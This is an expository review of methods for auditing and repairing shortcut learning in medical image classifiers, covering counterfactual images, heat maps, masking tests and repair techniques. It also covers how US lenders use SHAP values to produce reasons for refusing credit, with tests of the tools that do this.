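DeGrave and colleagues first discarded any pair whose two versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible flaws. An original image stayed in the audit only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers, so that all five were audited on the same cases. This left 92 clinical images, and the team used a similar number of dermoscopic images, 100. Across the five classifiers, this gave 960 pairs, or 1,920 generated images.

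The same two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show melanoma and then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned those descriptions into a menu for the rest, while still allowing new entries. The final list for dermoscopic images had 45 attributes, 29 about the lesion, 14 about the surrounding skin and 2 about the picture as a whole.

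Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in more than half of the pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a kind it had never trained on. The next two attributes for each classifier were:

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images |
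|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment network; pinker surrounding skin | Darker surrounding skin; number of colours |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Redness of the lesion; skin grooves | Redness of the lesion; redness of surrounding skin |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment network; number of colours | Number of colours; uneven pigment |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Atypical pigment network; patchiness | Darker surrounding skin; redness of surrounding skin |
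| SIIM-ISIC | Pinker surrounding skin; blue-white film | Darker surrounding skin; darker image |

Dermatologists themselves use atypical pigment networks, multiple colours and blue-white films to recognise melanoma. The classifiers' responses to the surrounding skin are more worrying, especially because they differed. Brown spots on that skin were associated with malignant versions for some classifiers and benign versions for others. Hair was usually associated with benign versions in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical images.

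Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Brown spots, for example, are not in the guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk. DeGrave cites a later study in which skin around melanomas showed sun damage more often than skin around harmless moles. An auditor who rejected every feature missing from the guidelines would probably reject some useful ones.

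When dermatologists chose the more suspicious image, their choices generally matched the classifiers' outputs, except for ModelDerm's. Scanoma's outputs matched their choices most closely, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with experts about what looks malignant therefore does not guarantee accuracy.

The counterfactuals also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. It misclassified another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have caught if the lesion had been paler and redder and the skin less hairy.

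### Frequency and strength of influence

The share of pairs in which dermatologists noted an attribute depends partly on how many images the attribute applies to, how easily the generator can produce it, and how readily a dermatologist notices it, so the share does not measure how strongly a classifier responds to the attribute. A faint change may greatly alter the classifier's output without anyone recording it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on which attributes changed and in which direction, but did not agree closely on how often.

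A more direct test is to alter one attribute and run the classifier again. Image-editing tools could not alter most of the attributes in isolation. They could not, for instance, add an atypical pigment network without changing other things. Colour is much easier to alter, so DeGrave and colleagues shifted all 20,260 dermoscopic images towards a range of tints and recorded the change in each classifier's output.

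Tinting the images changed the classifiers' outputs in the directions the dermatologists had found. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy and raised Scanoma's. The dermatologists had noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the largest average change at any tint was in DeepDerm's output, which fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A phone's automatic colour correction can produce similar colour shifts, so two photographs of the same mole might receive different results.

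Brightness was harder to test. Malignant versions of clinical images often had darker surrounding skin, particularly for SIIM-ISIC, which could mean that the classifiers rate dark-skinned patients as higher risk or that they respond to dim lighting. The team darkened the images in three ways and got conflicting results. The preprint presented the finding as a bias that the audit uncovered, but the revised text in DeGrave's dissertation leaves the cause open. The revised wording seems right, since darker skin and dimmer lighting look much the same in an image.

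### Access to weights, expert time and the generator's limits

This kind of audit requires a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, because training the generator involves calculating how small changes to an image would affect the classifier. The developers of two other well-known classifiers refused to provide their models' weights. ModelDerm's developers would not share their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the audit covers a 2018 predecessor of the product available to European patients.

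The team extracted the two phone apps' models from files that anyone can download. Outsiders can't do this when a company runs its model on its own servers. Consumers have little other information about such apps. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior member of the team, says that people who use them "don't know what they're getting".

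The dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, so examining all 960 would take each of them about 24 hours, not counting the screening. The audit also required training ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of image, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. This is a modest amount of time and computing for a company or regulator checking one product, but it would add up if every update needed a new audit.

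The audit might also miss a classifier's response to the size of a lesion, because generators of this type have difficulty with large changes of shape. It reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images, such as stitches, or about how attributes combine. Dermatologists can record only what they can see and name, and classifiers may use patterns for which medicine has no word. For example, neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find very difficult.

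Newer generators produce more convincing images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Experts could not distinguish the generated photographs of the retina from real ones, though they could often spot the generated cross-sectional scans. The researchers steered the generator with a blend of two classifiers to get realistic signs of disease. One was accurate, and the other was less accurate but trained to resist small disturbances. The blend suits their aim of teaching doctors and patients, but an auditor would have to work out which classifier caused a given change.

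The team diagnosed problems in the classifiers but did not retrain any of them to remove a suspect dependence, or trace one to its training data. Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, and that developers who knew this could correct it. Outsiders cannot check such a theory for the phone apps, because the developers have not published how they trained the apps.

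### Audits of chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Two later projects used counterfactual images to repair models as well as audit them. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, which adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. Its edits do not depend on the model being audited, so an auditor needs only the model's outputs. However, the auditor has to decide what to add, whereas the dermatology method can reveal features that nobody suspected.

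A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited X-rays, and they judged 93% of them realistic. The tool added the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight conditions tested, and the researchers dropped the other two from the audit. They then edited normal X-rays and ran four existing models on them, including two foundation models (large models trained for many uses). Adding one disease changed all four models' estimates for the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the estimated probability of every other condition.

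Some of these changes may have been correct, because the tool often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. It did so in 35% to 50% of images for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that detected an enlarged heart in those images was not necessarily using a shortcut. The evidence is stronger for conditions that the tool rarely added by accident, as when fluid in the lungs changed a model's estimate for a hernia.

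Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real X-rays in internal tests, and 1% to 11% higher on outside data for five of the six conditions. The new model relied much less on unrelated diseases, but after training on edited images with only one added disease each, it tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. This opposite fault was milder than the original one. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on outside data.

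Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that shows how a patient's X-ray would look if one attribute were different, such as the patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed, from front to back, so a classifier can treat the beam's direction as a sign of disease. The researchers found that the generator's images can reveal a classifier's reliance on shortcuts and help reduce it.

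Their checks also show how difficult it is to change only one feature of an image. When they asked the generator for a different view, a separate classifier confirmed the new view in 99.6% of images but recovered the patient's original status for fluid around the lungs in only 73%. The classifier's own errors may explain part of that shortfall. In the other cases, the generator had also added or removed fluid, which would mislead an auditor into attributing a change in the diagnosis to the view.

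*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem by not using a generator. Its method finds the parts of an image that cause the classifier's decision and uses them to build an altered image that changes the decision. The altered image need not look like it came from a real patient, because the aim is to audit one model, not to simulate disease. Doctors may find such images harder to describe in medical terms, which the dermatology audit relied on them to do.

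## Image classifiers with known faults: do explanations find them?

The dermatologists' audit found suspicious features in the skin-cancer classifiers, but nobody can say how much it missed, because nobody knows everything the classifiers had learned. To measure how often explanations find a fault, researchers need classifiers whose faults they already know, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

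### A classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

One well-known fault arose by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns the local patterns in an image into a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision (a score for ranking images that contain an object above images that do not) of 72% against 60%. On horses, the two scored almost the same, 81.6% and 80.5%.

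The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from a model's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the output. For one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed when the collection became a standard benchmark.

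When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier identified a horse. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people nearby.

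People first noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps automatically. It computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links each map to the maps most like it and looks for sets with many links inside them and few links between them. It also uses the links to calculate a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues before a large jump in the list indicates how many well-separated sets there are. A person then looks at a few maps from each set.

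For horses, the analysis produced four sets: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in portrait-format photographs; and tags in landscape-format photographs. The program found the tags without being told to look for them, which made this a successful check, but the researchers already knew about them. For aeroplanes, the analysis revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so software filled out the edges of rectangular ones. Around aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

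Clustering removes the need to guess what the shortcut is, but someone still has to recognise that a set of maps shows a fault. The shortcut also has to appear in similar places in many images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that shortcuts linked to patients' demographic traits can be spread across an image, with no consistent location.

### Planted faults in data, weights and inputs

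In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults in image classifiers and examined the heat maps that different attribution methods produced.

| Fault | How the researchers made it | What the heat maps looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Almost the same as with correct labels |
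| Damaged weights | Reset a trained network's layers to random values | Unchanged for some methods when later layers were random |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other images | Sometimes like those of a suitable network |

The network with the shortcut classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use them. Heat maps did well on this fault but much worse on the others. For mislabeled images, the researchers compared the map from a network that had learned the wrong label with the map from one that had learned the right label. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical, so a developer would have little chance of spotting the bad label.

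The result on damaged weights is more worrying, since some methods produced sensible outlines of objects even when the network's later layers contained random numbers. These methods, which include guided backpropagation, change how information passes back through the network, so their maps depend mainly on the image and the early layers. For unfamiliar inputs, the maps could look alike to a person even though their pixel rankings were often completely different.

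Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. They relied mainly on the predictions. When a classifier had learned from wrong labels, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the heat map method, and testers said they had rejected it because its predictions were wrong. When a classifier had learned a shortcut, most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but the median rating was 2 or 3 and some testers still recommended it.

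The testers may have relied on predictions partly because of the task. Anyone who can tell a pug from a beagle can see when a prediction is wrong, whereas people checking an X-ray classifier might have to depend more on the heat maps. The testers also didn't know about the planted faults, but the researchers did when they judged the maps themselves. The researchers' success with the bird and dog backgrounds therefore shows that heat maps can confirm a suspicion, which developers often don't have.

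### When the user does not know the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate the stage of a child's bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each training set, they added a shortcut to only one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

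They then checked that each network had learned what they intended. They added the shortcut to images that the network did not assign to the chosen class, and measured the share it now assigned to that class. They considered a network to rely on the shortcut if this share was above 85%, and to be clean if it was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

For heat maps, the researchers measured visual similarity in several ways. The detection score compares the shortcut network's map of a tagged image with a perfect map that highlights only the tag. The concern score compares the two networks' maps of an untagged image, and a high score means that the fault is hard to see without the tag. One version of the false-alarm score compares the clean network's map of a tagged image with the perfect map of the tag. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

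| Heat map method | Detection | Concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. On dog photographs, the input-gradient maps of the clean network resembled the perfect tag map slightly more (0.76) than those of the network that used the tag (0.71). A developer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore learn little about whether the network relied on it.

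The concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the fault on untagged images, although three of the four scores are low, meaning that the two networks' maps looked rather different. But any two separately trained networks differ somewhat, and a developer usually has no clean copy of the network to compare with.

All the heat map methods did poorly at revealing that the network relied on the blurred background. As with the skin images, highlighting an area does not show which of its properties the network uses.

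The same study tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a network's output for a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The method was less prone to false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it had difficulty detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the features a radiologist would normally examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results showed no sign of any shortcut.

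The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a particular test image. If the test image contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images did too, even when the shortcut was the blur. But a developer would have to choose a test image with the shortcut and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. About half had trained a model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts, and included a comparison group that saw predictions without any explanation. The median ratings were:

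| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Heat maps and concept activation helped a little, lowering the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the clean model's at 4. Training examples lowered both to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them distinguish the models. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rated the shortcut model below the middle of the scale.

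### Heat maps that highlight whatever stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggest a reason for the false alarms. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, no image had it. When networks trained on the first version were tested on images where the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs, their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had used the watermark.

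All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, including those trained on images without watermarks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel's attribution was positive or negative, which may have discarded useful information.

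The methods included layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study. The new results therefore cast some doubt on how that study interpreted its heat maps, but they do not overturn its conclusion. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of images and pasted it into others, which proved that the Fisher vector classifier used it, and their neural network's heat map hardly highlighted the same tag. But a heat map alone cannot replace such image-editing tests, so a highlighted tag should be treated as a reason to run them.

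### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They first showed that that study's similarity scores can be misleading. In a toy example, ideal heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the three measures and maps of random noise scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the scores barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one.

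Their alternative replaces the human user with a second machine-learned classifier, the detector. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the detector's accuracy on this test, and random guessing would score 50%.

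| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three shortcuts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. On the 3D shapes, the detector recognised the faulty networks almost perfectly from heat maps, even when the image had no shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

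This shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to see. But each detector learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect, and a developer who could build those networks would already know what to look for. The result therefore does not show that anyone can find an unknown shortcut this way. A closer test of the developer's problem would train a detector on some shortcuts and try it on others, using real photographs or X-rays instead of simple shapes. The findings of Adebayo and colleagues still hold for people who inspect explanations by eye.

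### Four types of error

Relying on a shortcut that people can name, such as a tag in the image, is only one reason a classifier makes mistakes. Explanations are most likely to reveal this type of fault because the same feature appears in many images and a developer can test its effect by adding or removing it.

When training images are mislabelled, the fault lies in images other than the one the classifier gets wrong. A heat map of the misclassified image cannot identify them, but a ranking of training examples can. In a small additional experiment, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by self-influence, which is the effect that training on an image has on the network's error for that image. Mislabelled images tend to score highly because the network can fit their labels only by memorising them. For 50 mislabelled images, a developer working down the list would have had to check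 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in a random order. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes judging such rankings by how many wrong labels they uncover and how much correcting those labels improves the model.

A third possibility is that the inputs have changed since training, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. The 2020 study suggests that heat maps don't reliably reveal this, since they can look normal on unfamiliar images. Comparing the new images with the training images is more direct and needs no explanation of the model.

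Some errors are isolated and have no identifiable cause. A classifier might misjudge one mole because of a combination of colour, texture and lighting that occurs in no other image. A heat map will still highlight part of the image, but the developer has no similar cases to compare it with. A counterfactual image can show a change that would have corrected the answer, as it did for some mistakes in the dermatology audit, but a developer cannot tell from one case whether training the classifier to respond differently would help or harm it on other images.

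Success with planted shortcuts is therefore weak evidence about errors in general. Researchers choose those shortcuts because they can name them, add them to images and measure their effect, which they cannot do with isolated errors. Suppose a classifier makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 images and a tag causes 25 of them. Even if an explanation revealed the tag and researchers repaired the fault perfectly, 35 mistakes would remain. Adebayo's two studies and the reply by Cardozo and colleagues did not measure how well explanations account for mistakes like those 35.

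### Masking tests

Developers can also look for shortcuts without using model explanations, by hiding the part of an image that should matter and checking whether the classifier still works. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85 and pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting additional information from the rest of the image.

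Some of that information could have been medically sound, since an enlarged heart, for instance, may still be visible when the lungs are hidden. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to examine a sample of the masked X-rays, and the resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, although the masked images looked unlike the training images, which may explain part of the difference.

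The masking test did not require anyone to guess the shortcut, but it also did not identify it. SHAP maps helped in some cases, for example by highlighting pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts. In images without lungs, they often highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP may miss features that affect a whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

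A classifier can also pass a masking test and still use a shortcut. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina, where doctors examine the optic disc. Without the disc, the AUC was close to chance, at 0.58 or 0.44 depending on the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, as expected of a sound classifier. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. SHAP had highlighted the disc, the right region, but could not show which of its properties the network used.

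### How developers repair a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the training objective, the training data or part of the network. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the main methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*.

The first method penalises attribution on a region that should not matter. Someone marks the region in the training images, for example by drawing a box around each tag. Training then makes the following sum as small as possible:

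L = L(labels) + λ × Σ m(p) a(p)²

L(labels) is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The sum runs over the pixels p of the training images, m(p) is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and a(p) is the pixel's attribution, such as how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the second penalty counts. At each training step, the computer calculates the predictions and attributions and adjusts the model's weights to reduce both penalties.

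Like saliency maps, this method works best when the shortcut has a clear location. It also needs faithful attributions, because otherwise the network could reduce them and still use the shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that any procedure built on attributions needs scrutiny for this reason.

The second method changes the balance of the training data. In the watermark example, 3,840 of the 4,800 dog photographs have a watermark and 960 do not, and the numbers are reversed for the 4,800 cat photographs. A developer could discard images from the two larger groups until all four groups have 960. The watermark would then no longer help predict the animal, but 60% of the photographs would be gone. Giving each image in the smaller groups four times as much weight achieves the same balance without discarding any. A related method, Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training to reduce the error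 of whichever group is doing worst.

Reweighting the training images works only if some of them contradict the shortcut. If every tagged photograph shows a horse, a classifier can't learn from reweighting that tagged photographs may show something else. The developer would have to crop out the tags or paste them onto other pictures.

The third method retrains only the last layer. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them for each class. The developer collects images in which the shortcut and the class are unrelated, and uses them to fit new weights for the last layer. This is fast and needs few images, but it can work only if the earlier layers have already learned sound features, so it cannot repair a network that has learned nothing about horses except their tags.

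Both balancing the data and retraining the last layer normally require someone to record which images contain the shortcut. A method called Just Train Twice avoids this by first training a weaker model, then giving more weight to the images that model gets wrong. These often include images that contradict the shortcut. One risk is that mislabelled images also receive more weight.

### Finding and repairing unknown shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

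Recent work tries to automate the search. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments and tabulates the average attribution of each, which revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a network relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data, and reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. This method doesn't require people to label shortcuts, but it does require a sound idea of what unbiased data look like. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes a possible bias, runs experiments on the classifier and revises its hypothesis. This is more like cutting and pasting the horse's tag than reading a heat map, because the agent tests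 its hypothesis by experiment.

*S²COPE* (2026) reports results for both finding and repairing a shortcut, using 29,967 images of skin lesions in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. Without any information about the patches, the system produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". The researchers then used existing patch labels to choose which descriptions to filter on, so the system found candidate shortcuts but did not identify the actual one by itself. The filter found 83% of the images with patches, and the researchers removed these and retrained the final part of the classifier. Before the repair, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion made the classifier wrong 74.9% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 59.9%, so most of the fault remained.

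Another approach repairs the classifier with counterfactual images, as Cooke and colleagues did with edited X-rays. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generator alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher (a person or another model) judges whether the object itself has changed. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this method outperformed other repairs on five datasets, without requiring anyone to know the shortcut in advance.

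Delzer and Bender compared it with four other repairs under harder conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and retraining the last layer, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender helped to develop that method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable. They also tested whether spectral relevance analysis, the clustering method from the horse study, could replace human labels of which images contain the shortcut. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images contradicted the shortcut. Having so few of these images also made it hard to choose between repairs, because a validation set with only a handful of them can't reliably show whether a repair has worked.

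## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States, and tests of the tools that produce them

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives examples of reasons an applicant would benefit from knowing, such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt. A lender that uses an opaque model therefore needs a way to find out why the model gave an applicant a low score.

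### What a refusal notice must contain

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A statement that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, gives lenders 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of the decision. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to mention the car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why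 a factor counted against someone, which is less than European law requires. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't indicate whether the period was too short.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. Listing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA, because the lender may have refused the applicant for reasons other than the score.

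### From SHAP values to reason codes

A lender can use SHAP to find the reasons a model gave a refused applicant a low score. The lender calculates the SHAP value of every feature for that applicant, ranks the features that lowered the score, and translates the top few into standard phrases called reason codes.

SHAP values depend on a comparison group because they divide up the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average. The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

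In this invented example, a lender adds up points for five features and approves anyone with at least 200. The applicant below has 140. In a model that adds up points, a feature's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the comparison group's average, at least in the common version of SHAP that fills in each unknown feature without regard to the known ones.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | SHAP value | Average of those who just passed | SHAP value |
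|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 52 | −7 | 68 | −23 |
| Share of credit limit used | 33 | 41 | −8 | 50 | −17 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 34 | −16 | 33 | −15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 14 | 26 | −12 | 24 | −10 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 27 | +3 | 28 | +2 |
| Total | 140 | 180 | −40 | 203 | −63 |

If the lender's notices give two reasons, the comparison with all applicants produces "length of credit history" and "recent applications for credit", while the comparison with people who barely passed produces "late payments" and "share of credit limit used". The two notices have no reason in common, even though the model, the applicant and the score are the same. They differ because most applicants in this example have some late payments, so this applicant's record looks ordinary among them, but people who pass have far fewer.

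A notice with four reasons would list the same four features whichever group the applicant is compared with, but in a different order. With hundreds of features, the choice of group can also change which four are listed. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from being approved. A lender that compared applicants with everyone it had approved would set a higher standard, since that group includes people who passed easily.

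Neither notice shows the applicant how to get a loan. If the applicant's late payments and credit use both improved to the average for applicants who barely passed, the score would rise by 40 points to 180, which is still too low for approval. The applicant can lengthen their credit history only by waiting.

How a lender groups features also affects the reasons it gives. Suppose "late payments" is three features, for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, with SHAP values of −9, −8 and −6 in the comparison with people who just passed. If the lender ranks features separately, the top three are credit use, credit history and recent applications, even though late payments together lowered the applicant's score the most. Because SHAP values add up, the lender can avoid this by summing the values of all features that share a reason code and ranking the totals.

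### How FinRegLab tested the tools

Lenders often buy explanation tools from specialist companies. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether such tools can do what American lending rules require. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, collaborated on the study with the Stanford business professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, and JPMorgan Chase was among the funders. The researchers knew of no other independent public evaluation of this kind.

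Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Each applied its own tools to the same lending models, and the research team added open-source tools. The models were trained on the credit records of a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017.

| Who built them | Models |
|---|---|
| Research team | Logistic regression; a simple neural network using few features; boosted trees (XGBoost); a complex neural network using hundreds of features |
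| Four of the companies | Random forest; a combination of generalized linear models; a combination of boosted-tree models; XGBoost with and without a monotonicity constraint; one model of undisclosed design |

A monotonicity constraint forces a model's output to move in only one direction as a feature increases, so an extra late payment, for example, can never improve an applicant's score. This makes the model's behaviour easier to describe.

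Real credit data do not include the true reasons for a model's decisions, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests of what they call fidelity, meaning whether a tool reliably identifies features related to those decisions. In the first, they took the features a tool had named for a refused applicant and looked at other applicants with similar values for those features. If the features drove the refusal, the model should have refused many of these applicants too.

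In the second test, they changed the named features in a favourable direction, ran the model again and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They compared this with the fall from changing randomly chosen features, and with the fall from changing features closely correlated with the named ones. Random features are easy to beat in a model with hundreds of inputs, since many of them hardly matter, but correlated features are much harder to beat because they carry nearly the same information about the applicant as the named ones.

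Some tools passed both tests, but others picked features that did no better than correlated features, or even random ones. A lender that used one of the weaker tools would have trouble showing that its notices gave the actual reasons for refusal, as Regulation B requires. The tools that did well tended to do so on both simple and complex models, and those that did badly had poor results even on the simple ones. But the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that uses one.

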